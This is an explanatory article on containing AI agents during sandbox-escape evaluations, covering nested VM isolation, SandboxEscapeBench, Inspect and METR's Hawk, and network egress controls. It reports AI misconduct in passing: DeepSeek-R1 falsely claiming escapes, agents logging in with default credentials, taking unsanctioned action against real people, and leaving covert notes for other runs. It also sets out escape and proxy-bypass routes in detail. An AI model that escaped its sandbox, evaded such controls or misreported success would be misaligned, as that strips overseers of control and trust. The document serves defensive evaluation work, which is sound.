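# Nested isolation for running sandbox escape evaluations safely

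## Why testing for escape needs a second barrier

A sandbox escape evaluation tests whether an AI agent can break out of the isolated environment in which it runs. An AI agent here is a language model that can use tools, usually a command line, over many steps without a person approving each one. Evaluators run these tests to learn how far they can trust the isolation around such agents. Nested isolation is a way to run the tests safely by putting the environment under test inside a second one, which is meant to contain the agent if the first one fails.

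Most agent tests need only one barrier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating models. Inspect is the harness, the trusted program that calls the model, passes its commands along and scores the run. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, the shell commands and code that a model writes often need to run in a separate environment, or sandbox. If an agent working on a programming task deletes the wrong files, only files in the sandbox are lost, and the evaluator starts a fresh one. AISI classifies this protection by which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox keeps the model off the underlying machine, and what the model can reach over the network.

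In an escape test, the agent is told to break out of its sandbox. If that sandbox were the only barrier, a successful agent would reach the evaluator's own machine, including the test harness and any passwords and keys stored there. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 escape tasks that run inside a second sandbox. The paper points out that anyone can already test a model insecurely by telling it to escape onto a real machine. Another containment benchmark, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, requires users to explicitly acknowledge its security risks before it will run, but that acknowledgement does not contain an agent that escapes.

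### Containers and their shared kernel

The sandbox under test is usually a container, which is a group of processes that have a restricted view of a machine but share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs send the kernel requests, known as system calls, to open files, start other programs or use the network. Whoever controls the kernel controls everything that runs on it.

VMware describes a Linux container as a combination of kernel settings; Linux has no single object that corresponds to one. Namespaces limit what the container's processes can see, control groups limit how much processor time and memory they can use, and security modules add rules about what they may do. The security firm NCC Group also lists reduced root capabilities, which means the administrator account inside a container lacks some of its normal powers. A container can look like a separate computer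 from the inside, but every container on the machine sends its system calls to the same kernel, which also enforces the separation between them.

Container isolation can fail in three places. The first is configuration. Someone may give the container more than it needs, such as full administrator powers, write access to the host machine's directories, or a connection to the service that manages all the containers. The agent can then escape with the permissions it already has, without exploiting a software bug.

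The container runtime, the program that sets up and starts containers, can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one in runc, a common runtime, that its maintainers have since patched. The runtime left open a reference to a directory on the underlying machine, and a specially crafted container could use it to access that machine's files.

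The kernel is the most serious case. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in small virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. An attacker who exploits such a bug takes over the component that enforces the restrictions.

Marchand and colleagues propose tight configuration as the remedy for the first of these failures and timely patching for known flaws in the runtime and the kernel. Neither protects against a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers when an attacker uses it. Patching is also irrelevant when evaluators have deliberately included a flaw for an escape test.

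Wrapping the container in another container would not help much either, because both would depend on one kernel, and one kernel flaw would open both. Any guard software on that kernel would be vulnerable to the same flaw. Red Hat (2026) makes this point about OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents, noting that when its supervisor and network proxy share a kernel with the agent, a kernel-level attack could corrupt the enforcement mechanism as well as bypass it.

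### Which kernel receives the agent's requests

The easiest way to compare the alternatives to a plain container is by which kernel receives the agent's system calls and what the agent would still have to break after taking over that kernel.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel, running on a real one. A hypervisor, which is software that relies on processor support, runs the VMs and keeps them apart. An agent in a container inside a VM sends its requests to the VM's kernel. If the agent exploits a flaw in that kernel, it takes control of the VM, but Red Hat notes that the real machine's kernel is unaffected. To escape the VM, the agent needs a second flaw, either in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards that the VM uses to communicate with the outside.

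A microVM is a virtual machine with most of those simulated devices removed, so that it starts fast and exposes less code to attack. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* cites the project's own figures of a start-up time below 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. *Tracekit Box* puts the start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The security argument is the same as for a full VM. In *SideKernel* (2026), a microVM sandbox for coding agents, the agent interacts only with a cut-down guest kernel and would have to break the program that runs the microVM before it could reach the user's machine.

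gVisor, a Google project, takes another route. It is a kernel written as an ordinary program, which handles a container's system calls in place of the real kernel. Its main component, the Sentry, does not pass those calls through, though it does make a limited set of calls of its own to the kernel underneath. An attacker must therefore subvert the Sentry first and then find a flaw that this smaller set of calls can trigger. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below full virtualization because of that remaining dependence on the operating system.

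| Arrangement | What handles the agent's system calls | What still separates the agent from the real machine if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Container alone | The real machine's kernel | Nothing |
| Container with gVisor | A kernel written as an ordinary program | The limits on gVisor's own calls to the real kernel |
| Container in a VM | The VM's kernel | The hypervisor and the simulated devices |
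| Container in a microVM | The microVM's kernel | The hypervisor and a few simulated devices |

Another drawback of gVisor for escape tests is that it replaces the Linux kernel with different code, so the agent could not reach a Linux kernel flaw that the evaluators want it to attack. In a VM, the evaluators can install an old, vulnerable kernel while the real machine keeps a patched one. With a plain container, they would have to run the vulnerable kernel on the real machine.

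Most security bodies rank VMs above containers. The usual reason, given by MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used security catalogues, is that an operating system's kernel typically exposes more to attack than a hypervisor does. The security blogger raesene (2022) quotes Microsoft's stronger position on its own Windows products, that process-isolated containers provide no security boundary and hypervisor-isolated ones do. A Hansen Partnership blog post disagreed with the ranking, arguing from measurements of Nabla, an IBM container design, that a container can be twice as secure as a hypervisor. But the post conceded that nobody had yet established the full extent of exposure to a malicious application, which is what an escape test runs. Its result is a reason to doubt that VMs are always safer, but it gives little support for running an escape test without one.

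### Two machines called "host"

"Host" can mean the machine running a container or the machine running a virtual machine, so a container inside a VM has two hosts. Marchand and colleagues use the word for both. In their setup, the agent succeeds by reading a file on the "host", meaning the VM, but remains isolated from the "host" where Inspect is running, meaning the machine outside the VM.

The *container host* is the virtual machine that runs the tested container, and it is the agent's target. The evaluators leave a secret string, called a flag, on the container host, and an agent proves it has escaped by reading the flag. The *physical host* is the real machine that runs the virtual machine, and the agent must never reach it. The inner sandbox is the container or Kubernetes pod (a small group of containers managed as a unit) being tested, so an escape from it is a test result. The outer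 sandbox is the virtual machine together with any restrictions the evaluators place on its network connections. An escape from the outer sandbox is a security incident.

### What the agent starts with

A threat model describes what an attacker has, knows and wants. In conventional computer security, much of the attacker's work is gaining access. Marchand and colleagues skip that stage because anyone who deploys an agent with a command line has already given it access. Their agent starts with a shell inside the container and, in most tasks, administrator rights there. It has the standard command-line tools and a network connection to both the container host and the internet, but no search tool.

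The evaluators tell the agent that it is in a container, that its goal is to escape to the virtual machine, and where the flag is. They do not tell it which weakness to use, except in separate runs that measure the effect of a hint. Nobody watches for intrusions, so the agent does not need to be stealthy, and its only limit is a budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

This threat model excludes escapes through the hypervisor, leaks through hardware side channels such as timing, and attempts to talk a human operator into helping. Every task also uses a documented type of vulnerability with a known working exploit, so that evaluators can compare models on a fixed set of flaws. These limits are sensible for scoring, but they don't restrict what an agent might do. Whoever builds the outer sandbox has to allow for an agent that ignores the planted flaw and finds another one,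 possibly a zero-day, and has to decide what the agent will be able to do once it is out.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, makes the harsher assumption that the attacker has already left the sandbox and controls the kernel of the VM around it. The design therefore relies on nothing inside that VM to contain the agent. An escape test should make the same assumption, because a successful kernel exploit gives the agent control of the container host's kernel. *Airlock* also treats the physical host and its hypervisor as untrusted, and uses special processor features to protect the supervising software from both. The main weakness of the simpler nested setup is that it depends on the hypervisor being secure.

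An attacker may not need to break a kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that exploiting a vulnerable host service over the network can work just as well. Even a strong VM is therefore a weak outer sandbox if its network connection is carelessly configured.

### Being able to escape and agreeing to try

A model may refuse to attempt an escape, and it is easy to mistake that refusal for containment. Rashidi distinguishes jailbreaking, which concerns what someone can persuade a model to say or decide, from execution security, which concerns what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. The organizers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, made the same distinction in their rules, which excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary.

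In the transcripts that Marchand and colleagues examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and language resembling a refusal appeared partway through about 46% of its runs. Models often continued after such a refusal and finished the task. In 92.3% of the runs that GPT-5.2 failed, it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out. A low score may therefore reflect a model that declined or gave up, so by itself it is weak evidence of the container's strength. A model's own report of success is no better as evidence. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed to have escaped in 86.7% of its failed runs, though the benchmark gave no credit for those claims because it counts only an exact copy of the flag.

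The evaluator cannot count on refusals for safety either, given that the whole purpose of the prompt is to get the model to try.

### How strong the outer barrier should be

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that standard container runtimes generally do not provide a strong security boundary on their own, according to Marchand and colleagues' summary of its guidance on cloud services and containers. For ordinary systems, the NCSC recommends hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

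The NCSC's arrangement has the same layout as a nested escape test, but its inner container adds protection. In an escape test, the evaluators may have deliberately weakened the inner container, and they expect some agents to get through it, so they should count it as no protection, which leaves only the bare minimum.

The NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes levels of isolation for computing resources, from none, where an agent shares a machine with other work, to dedicated hardware. The NCSC advises using several layers of isolation and checking their configuration regularly, because agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports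 that the NCSC also recommends running agents separately from supporting infrastructure where possible. For an escape test, that means keeping the harness off the container host.

Before today's AI agents existed, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that even testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system of human-level ability or above, might not be safe. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) divided containment into seven subproblems, including threat modelling, human error and "graceful degradation", the ability of a system to stay secure when one of its parts fails. For graceful degradation, they proposed nested layers, so that an attacker can begin to probe an outer layer only after breaking all the inner ones. They advised building the layers from different kinds of mechanism. A container inside a VM follows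 this advice, unlike a container inside another container.

However, they classed hardware virtualization as "light containment", convenient enough for researchers to accept but unlikely to hold a superintelligent system. Every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. They also considered unplugging the network insufficient, since a disconnected program could still tamper with the test, the monitoring or the hardware. So they also wanted intrusion detection, preferably in the outer layers, where a contained program would have more trouble finding and disabling it.

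## Putting the container inside a disposable virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench uses this layering. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* calls it a "sandbox-within-a-sandbox". The outer layer is a hardened VM that exists for only one run.

### One run from start to finish

In Inspect, a sample is a single attempt at a task. Marchand and colleagues ran five samples of each task for each model. Inspect gives each sample its own sandbox, so running one model on all 18 tasks meant creating 90 VMs.

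A sandbox provider, which is a plugin for one kind of environment, creates the sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* explains that Inspect calls the provider once per configuration for slow work such as building images, then again at the start of each sample. For an escape task, the provider has the hypervisor create a VM. The flag is then placed in the VM's filesystem, and the container runtime starts and launches the tested container. The flag is outside all of the container's namespaces, so an agent cannot open the file while the container is intact.

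The agent then works in a loop. The model reads the task, writes its reasoning and requests an action, and the harness carries out the action and returns the output. Marchand and colleagues gave the model two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that submits a flag. The harness sends each shell command to the VM, where the container runtime executes it inside the container. If the model replies without using a tool, the harness sends a message telling it to continue. The run also continues after a wrong submission. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run, and 94 in one run. The token budget was 2.5 million in the original experiments and 100 million for models released later.

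The harness checks each submission against the flag. In some runs, the researchers also gave the model a working solution script to test whether the layers had made a task impossible.

When the sample ends, Inspect calls the provider again to remove the sandbox, which here is the whole VM. Removing it matters more than in an ordinary coding test because a successful agent may have altered the container host. For example, one of the runtime tasks contains a flaw that lets a container overwrite the program that starts containers. If the evaluators reused that VM, the next agent would start on a machine that the previous agent had already broken into. Destroying the VM also ends any programs the agent left running after the harness stopped relaying commands.

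The clean-up is automatic but doesn't always happen. UK AISI notes that stopping an evaluation from the keyboard can interrupt the clean-up, and Inspect has a setting that skips it so that researchers can examine a sandbox afterwards. Inspect tries again once the whole evaluation is over, and a manual command can remove anything that remains. A forgotten sandbox usually just wastes memory, but after an escape test it may be a machine under the agent's control with a live network connection, so it is worth checking through the hypervisor or cloud provider that the VM is gone.

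In the longer runs, exploits occasionally crashed the container or the entire VM. Marchand and colleagues call these inner and outer crashes, and score both as failures because the agent can do nothing further. Outer crashes typically followed attacks on the kernel. If the container had been running directly on the physical host, those attacks would have hit the host's own kernel, and the crash could have taken down the harness too.

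### Where the model and the credentials sit

The model runs outside the sandbox, on its developer's servers or on hardware that the evaluator controls, and only its commands reach the container. An escape therefore gives the agent another machine on which to run commands, but does not move the model. The agent loses access to that machine when the harness stops relaying its commands, except through any programs it has left there.

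Inspect's harness calls the model's provider from outside the sandbox, so the keys for those calls don't need to be anywhere the agent can read. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a distinguishing feature of Inspect.

| Part | Where it is | What separates it from the agent's shell |
|---|---|---|
| Tested container | Inside the VM | Nothing; the agent starts here |
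| Flag | On the container host | The container, which the evaluators have weakened |
| Harness, with its keys and logs | Outside the VM | The container, then the hypervisor and any network limits |
| Model | On the provider's or evaluator's servers | The same barriers, plus the security of those servers |

A sandbox contains only the work that a tool sends into it. AISI warns that setting up a container does not move the code of tools, agents or scorers into it, so this code still runs as part of the evaluation process. A web search tool, for example, reaches the internet from outside the container even if the container has no network. SandboxEscapeBench gives the model no such tool, but adding one to an escape test opens a route that the VM does not cover.

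The command channel is also a risk, because it carries output back to the harness and, after an escape, the agent controls the machine sending that output. UK AISI raises the possibility that sandboxed agents will use injection attacks to try to reach Inspect's own Python code, and says it is considering mitigations. Such an attack would get past the hypervisor without needing a flaw in it. Inspect limits what comes back, by default to 10 MB for a command's output and 100 MB for a file, but those limits are meant to stop a runaway program from hanging the evaluation and would not block a short malicious reply.

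Shared folders can also let an agent bypass the boundary. For its ordinary Docker sandboxes, Inspect blocks any shared folder that would give the container write access to the machine it runs on. AISI explains that an agent with write access to even one directory might rewrite the configuration file there to give later sandboxes more privileges. A writable folder shared between a VM and the physical host would carry much the same risk. Inspect's check covers only folders, however, and AISI cautions that privileged containers, host devices and a connection to Docker's control service can still expose the host.

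Escape tests plant those faults on purpose, so the machine underneath has to be disposable. However, Inspect Evals by default runs SandboxBench, the benchmark whose users are asked to acknowledge its risks, with a privileged container on Docker. Unless the user supplies a VM, the container host is whatever machine is running Docker.

### A kernel with known flaws

The VM also lets evaluators boot a flawed kernel that would be unsafe on the physical host. Six of Marchand and colleagues' 18 tasks concern the kernel layer. One uses Linux 4.4.1 and another uses 4.8.1, both from 2016.

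The kernel tasks need more than one kernel version. One planted flaw, in the kernel's checker for small programs that users load into it, affects versions 4.4 to 4.14. Another, in the handling of cached file pages, affects version 5.8 onwards. With VMs, each task can have its own kernel, whereas an evaluator with a single spare computer would have to replace the kernel between tasks.

Old kernels have vulnerabilities other than the ones evaluators want to test. In two tasks, agents escaped through a different vulnerability from the intended one in the same kernel. The researchers blocked one of these escapes by disabling the affected kernel feature for that task, but left it enabled in the task meant to test it. They blocked the other by removing a privilege from the container.

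### Where the hardening goes

The tested container is weak on purpose, so the outer sandbox has to be hardened. The boundary around the VM, meaning the hypervisor, the simulated devices and the network connection, has to be free of known flaws. Marchand and colleagues describe the outer layer as having no known vulnerabilities, but that can't be literally true of a VM running a flawed 2016 kernel.

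Hardening inside the VM helps keep the evaluation's results valid. During development, agents twice reached the flag without exploiting the container's weakness. They logged in to the container host over the internal network, using the VM software's publicly known default credentials. The outer sandbox kept them from the physical host both times, but the logins would have counted as container escapes, a skill the models hadn't shown. The researchers therefore disabled password logins and had each VM replace the default key when it starts.

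### Local, cloud and dedicated machines

To create the outer VM, Marchand and colleagues wrote a new provider for Vagrant, HashiCorp's tool for managing VMs, and used it to develop their tasks. They also tested the benchmark on EC2, Amazon's service for renting VMs. AISI's toolkit also supports Proxmox, a platform for running VMs on one's own servers (UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists the maintainers).

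| Provider | Where the VM runs | Who maintains the plugin | Reported use in SandboxEscapeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagrant | Usually the evaluator's own machine | Jason Gwartz, one of the paper's authors | Development of the tasks |
| EC2 | Amazon's data centres | AISI | Testing |
| Proxmox | A server running Proxmox | AISI | None |

Vagrant is the easiest to start with, because it works on ordinary hardware and with many hypervisors, including QEMU, VirtualBox, KVM and VMware. The strength of the outer barrier depends on the hypervisor, so a report of an escape test should name the hypervisor and its version. If the harness runs on the same computer as the VM, an agent that broke out through the hypervisor would be on the same computer as the harness and its keys.

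With EC2, the harness can run on a different machine, and Amazon maintains the hypervisor. But the evaluator can't inspect that hypervisor, and the VM sits in a cloud account that may contain other systems, which makes the network rules more important. Proxmox lets the evaluator dedicate a whole server to dangerous tests, but someone has to patch and configure it. UK AISI recommends its Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations.

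Moving a container-based test to the Vagrant or Proxmox plugin takes some work. According to AISI, neither plugin accepts the standard Docker files that define most Inspect environments, so the evaluator has to describe the VM separately.

### Tooling, host and network

AISI's sandboxing protocol helps evaluators choose among these arrangements. According to UK AISI's summary, the protocol has separate axes for the model's tools (*tooling*), the protection of the underlying machine (*host*) and the network (*network*). The tooling axis includes whether the model can execute code at all. AISI intends technical staff and the senior people responsible for an evaluation to decide the level of isolation case by case. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* announces a newer guide that follows the same principle of matching containment to the risk of the work.

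In an escape test, tooling isolation has to be loose, because an agent without a shell could hardly attempt the task, and part of the host isolation is itself under test. Safety therefore depends on the outer part of the host isolation and on network isolation. Marchand and colleagues gave their agents internet access, so their experiments relied mostly on host isolation.

AISI's announcement does not specify a minimum rating for escape tests. When AISI published the toolkit in 2025, it was mainly concerned with agents that damage infrastructure by accident, though it was already running more tests of deliberate escape and had begun researching defences against models that attack their sandboxes. The toolkit's other two plugins, for Docker Compose and Kubernetes, work well when the risk is accidental damage, but on their own they don't provide the second barrier that a deliberate escape test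 needs.

### Hawk, a platform built to refuse weak containers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models, uses its open-source platform, Hawk, to run Inspect evaluations on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. SandboxEscapeBench builds a virtual machine around one weak container, whereas Hawk has to run many people's evaluations side by side and keep every container as secure as the task permits.

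Hawk separates the harness from the sandbox much as Inspect does, but handles credentials more carefully. METR's *Architecture* describes a harness that runs in its own pod, while the agent's commands run in other pods in a separate administrative area of the cluster. The harness sends its model requests through a proxy called Middleman. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* specifies that the harness identifies itself to the proxy with a short-lived token, never with a model provider's key. A separate service issues cloud credentials that expire quickly and cover a single job. An agent that took over the harness would get the token and any secrets the user had supplied for the job, but not a permanent key to the model provider's service.

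METR's *Isolation Levels* defines two levels of protection that users can choose between. At *standard*, the agent usually gets an ordinary container, and the task's files set its network access. The container has no internet access by default and lacks the administrator privilege that most container escapes need. But it shares a kernel with the cluster machine it runs on, which METR calls a node, and other sandboxes may share that node. At *strict*, Hawk removes most of the container's privileges, takes control of the network away from the task, and uses a runtime that keeps the container off the node's kernel.

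| Runtime in Hawk | What handles the agent's system calls | When Hawk uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The node's kernel | By default at *standard* |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, running as a program on the node | At *strict*, where Nitro is unavailable or unsuitable |
| Nitro Sandbox | A separate kernel in a microVM, on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor | At *strict*, if the operator has set it up |
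| Kata | A separate kernel in a microVM | When the user asks for it by name |

Kata Containers runs pods inside small VMs. Hawk uses it through a package called glovebox, which adds a signed kernel, a tighter hypervisor configuration and an egress proxy outside the VM. In this setup, METR relies on the hypervisor, as SandboxEscapeBench does, to contain an agent that has taken over the VM's kernel.

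Hawk's most useful safety rule is that a *strict* evaluation does not start if the platform cannot apply one of that level's controls. For instance, Hawk stops with an error if the cluster has no hardened runtime, or if a task specifies internet access that the evaluation's configuration has not granted. Without this rule, a researcher could request isolation, get a plain container because of a gap in the cluster's setup, and find out only after an agent had escaped.

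Where *strict* normally means a Nitro microVM, Hawk moves certain sandboxes to gVisor instead, such as those with an attached storage volume, and records the reason in the harness's log. Both runtimes satisfy the level's definition, but the agent may face a different barrier from the one the researcher had in mind. Naming Nitro explicitly prevents the substitution. None of the hardened runtimes can pass through a graphics processor, so Hawk refuses tasks that need one unless the user sets an exception. With the exception, the part of the sandbox that needs the processor runs as an ordinary container on the node's kernel.

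Hawk's other rules conflict with escape tests. At both levels, the cluster rejects privileged containers, folders mounted from the node, and containers that share the node's view of running processes. It forbids almost all added privileges, changes to kernel settings, and the access tokens that would let a sandbox send commands to the cluster. These rules would exclude at least nine of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 tasks if evaluators ran its weak containers directly as Hawk pods. The tasks that depend on an old kernel would fail for a different reason, because the evaluator cannot choose a pod's kernel.

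There is also no easy way to turn the rules off for one test. METR assumes that code in a task can bypass every check in the harness, so the cluster itself inspects the final specification of each pod, and a task's configuration cannot extend the list of permitted settings. This is the right choice for a shared platform, because the node beneath a pod may be running somebody else's evaluation and stays in service afterwards. Hawk gives each attempt a new pod, disk and set of network rules, and destroys them at the end, but destroying a pod does not repair a node that an agent has taken over.

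Hawk does allow a different kind of escape test, in which the agent attacks the platform's real sandbox rather than a planted flaw. METR warns that inside gVisor, some sensitive controls look open even though an ordinary container would lock them, because gVisor imitates them. Writing to the imitation does not affect the node, so METR advises evaluators to judge a breakout by whether the agent reached the host. This is also the reason for using a flag. A test against the real sandbox would need its own barrier around the node, since an agent that escaped would be on a cluster machine.

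To test planted flaws, the evaluator would have to supply a separate VM, for example through Inspect's EC2 plugin, and run the weak container inside it. Hawk would still keep the model provider's keys out of the sandbox, as it does with every sandbox provider. However, METR designed the network guarantees for Kubernetes and tells users to check the isolation of EC2 and other sandbox providers themselves.

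### Boundaries on paper

This kind of documentation shows where the designers meant each boundary to be. That is enough to find a missing layer (Hawk's *standard* level, for example, has no kernel boundary) or a rule that conflicts with a planned test. The documentation may also disclose gaps, as when METR acknowledges that a compromised harness with enough permissions could still change its own network policies, because the cluster's checks cover only pods.

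The operator has to check whether a particular installation matches the design. METR recommends starting with one small run and reading back what the sandbox is allowed to reach. SandboxEscapeBench's VMs, for example, had default logins that nobody had intended as a way in, and the researchers discovered them when agents used them.

A sandbox can also contain an agent and still expose information its designers hadn't considered. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with no external network access apart from internal proxies for calling language models, and asked it to explore. Without escaping, the agent identified AISI by name, partly from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of AISI's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. An agent planning an escape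 could use this kind of information, and a diagram of the sandbox would not have shown that it was available.

Anthropic has had similar surprises with its own agent products. Its engineers have put the most effort into containment, and they say many of their most surprising security failures have also occurred there.

The hypervisor is the hardest boundary to judge from a design. Marchand and colleagues did not set out to test it, so a run that ended inside the VM is very weak evidence about whether the agent could have escaped.

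## Closing the network around the virtual machine

A virtual machine protects the physical host's memory, files and kernel, but it usually has a simulated network card that carries traffic to other machines. An agent that has escaped onto the container host can use that card as any administrator would. If it finds a database with a weak password on the same network, it can log in and copy the data without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor.

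Marchand and colleagues leave this route open in SandboxEscapeBench by letting the agent connect to both the container host and the internet. Some tasks need the connection to the container host because the planted flaws include mistakes in a Kubernetes cluster's network rules. Internet access mainly lets the agent download tools. The nesting protects only the physical host, so anyone who runs the benchmark has to close the network separately.

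The rules that close the network around the VM have to be enforced outside it, because an agent that controls the container host's kernel also controls that machine's firewall and Docker settings. Inspect can start a container with no network at all, but the container host's kernel enforces that setting, so it no longer restricts an agent that has escaped the container. Rules on the physical host or in the cloud provider's network still apply after an escape. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face describes a new design with two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, and controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary.

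### The ways out

The safe starting point for internet access is *deny by default*, which means the network blocks every connection unless a rule permits it. Many sandboxes do the opposite. E2B, a commercial sandbox service, lets every sandbox reach the internet unless the user turns this off, according to its documentation page *Internet access*. Vercel also gives its sandboxes unrestricted access by default.

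Inspect's default is safer but easy to undo by accident. AISI explains that the Docker configuration Inspect generates has no network, but a configuration file written by the user replaces it, and Docker then allows outgoing internet access. A researcher who writes such a file only to set a memory limit therefore also enables internet access, unless the file disables it. Some evaluators allow access on purpose, as in the cyber test described in AISI's *Incident Report*, where agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

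Access to the evaluator's internal network can be more dangerous than access to the internet, because internal services often trust any machine that can reach them. On Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, a cluster-wide policy stops every sandbox from connecting to the main private network in the evaluator's cloud account, or to the networks that the cluster's machines and pods use. METR specifies that even a sandbox with full internet access cannot reach other pods, the cluster's machines or the Kubernetes control interface.

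Cloud machines also have an internal metadata service that needs blocking, which gives a machine information about itself from a fixed address. In Amazon's cloud, that information can include temporary credentials for the machine's role in the account. An agent with administrator rights on a rented VM could request those credentials and, if the role allows it, start new machines outside the sandbox. Hawk blocks the metadata address for Amazon's rented VMs and the similar address that gives credentials to Kubernetes pods. An evaluator who rents the outer VM directly should also give it no role, so that the service has no credentials to return if the block fails.

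Evaluators also have to keep runs apart, or one agent could attack another's VM or send the other agent the answer. Two VMs on the same network can connect to each other unless a rule prevents it. Hawk lets a sandbox connect only to pods from the same sample and to permitted outside hosts. METR cautions that this rule applies on the sender's side, and that the area of the cluster the sandboxes share does not isolate them by itself.

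Blocking direct connections between runs does not isolate them if they share a service that accepts writes. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on an internal package server, using a login that OpenAI had given to many runs for downloading software. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability to do this.

Management connections are harder to close, because the harness needs a way to send commands into the sandbox. Hawk's harness normally sends them through the Kubernetes control interface, which the sandbox's network rules do not affect. For a microVM with a network card, Hawk instead opens one port to the harness's part of the cluster. It opens a remote-login port only when a human takes the test for comparison, and METR acknowledges that a person with such a login could connect the sandbox to their own machine. The default logins in SandboxEscapeBench's VMs were a management connection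 of this kind. An evaluator can limit the risk by replacing such logins and accepting management traffic only from the harness.

Tools that run on the model provider's servers bypass all these rules. Some providers build web search, code execution and connections to outside services into their model's interface. When a model uses one of these tools, the provider's servers run it, so no traffic leaves the VM. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests that are not specifically about them.

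Hawk can enforce this for evaluations at *strict*, the tighter of its two isolation levels, if the operator has enabled the restriction and the evaluation uses restricted credentials. Middleman, the proxy that carries Hawk's model requests, then rejects any request that uses the provider's web search or gives the provider's code execution tool network access. It also rejects images and files given by web address, because the provider's servers would have to fetch them, but accepts those included in the request itself. The error message does not name the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test might read it. The restriction does not apply to individual tasks that a researcher marks as *strict* inside a *standard* evaluation, because all the tasks in the evaluation share one access token.

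### How Hawk admits named hosts

A *strict* evaluation on Hawk starts with no internet access, and the researcher lists the hosts it needs. Each entry must be an exact name, so allowing a site does not allow its subdomains. The researcher's list replaces any list in the task itself. If a needed host is missing, the only sign is failed connections during the run, and someone reading the scores could mistake their effect for a weakness in the model.

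Traffic to the listed hosts goes through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards permitted outgoing traffic and blocks the rest. Hawk makes programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's own certificate, so the proxy can decrypt each request. It checks the request, then opens a separate encrypted connection to the destination. An ordinary firewall filters mainly by address and port and cannot inspect encrypted requests.

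This lets Hawk limit the types of request as well as the hosts. For a listed host, the proxy accepts only requests for data or for information about that data, with at most one byte of content attached, so ordinary file uploads fail. Copying a public code repository involves submitting some data, so the proxy makes an exception for three large code-hosting sites, where an agent can download a repository but cannot upload changes. Researchers can write narrower rules for anything else. One of METR's example rules limits GitHub access to copying repositories from a single organisation.

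An agent might try to disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. Some web servers accept a header that changes a request's type after it arrives, so the proxy removes such headers. It also converts different spellings of the same web path to a standard form before comparing them with the rules.

An agent might also use the proxy to send requests to addresses that the sandbox cannot reach directly, an attack called server-side request forgery. For example, the owner of a permitted domain name could point that name at an address inside the evaluator's network. Hawk's proxy therefore refuses to connect to private addresses, even when a permitted name points to one.

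If a task needs a password or token for an outside service, the proxy can add it to requests after they leave the sandbox, so the agent can use the service without being given the credential. But a web page that repeats a request back to the sender would reveal the credential, so METR tells researchers to specify the exact paths for which the proxy may add it to requests.

None of this helps if the agent can bypass the proxy. In the OpenClaw experiment, described in AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers added a proxy to hide AISI's internal addresses, but the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to external services. On Hawk, programs find the proxy through settings inside the sandbox. An escaped agent could delete these settings, but a program that ignores them cannot reach the named hosts.

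The strictest version removes the network card from the VM. By default, a *strict* sandbox in a Nitro microVM has no card if it uses no network. Kata, the other microVM runtime, has a *lockdown* network for single-container tasks. A VM on this network has no card either, and a small relay program inside it passes each connection to a proxy on the cluster machine. When a program looks up a host's address, the cluster machine returns a placeholder, so the real address never reaches the VM. An agent with full control of the VM could take over the relay, but could reach only the proxy through it.

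A task with several cooperating containers can use Kata's *peer* network. Each VM then has a network card that reaches only the task's other containers and the cluster's DNS server, and internet traffic still goes through Kata's proxy. The third option, *open*, gives the VM an ordinary network card and does not use the proxy. For an escape test, *lockdown* fits best if the whole test can run inside one VM, as SandboxEscapeBench's tests do.

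### What a permitted host still allows

An agent can still send data to a permitted host. METR's example is an upload to a package index, which Kata's own proxy does not prevent. Hawk's newer proxy blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still send data in the address or headers of a permitted request, even if the host returns nothing useful. Some sites also make changes in response to requests that should only fetch a page. The simplest protection is to keep real credentials and private files off the container host, so that a successful agent finds little worth sending besides the flag.

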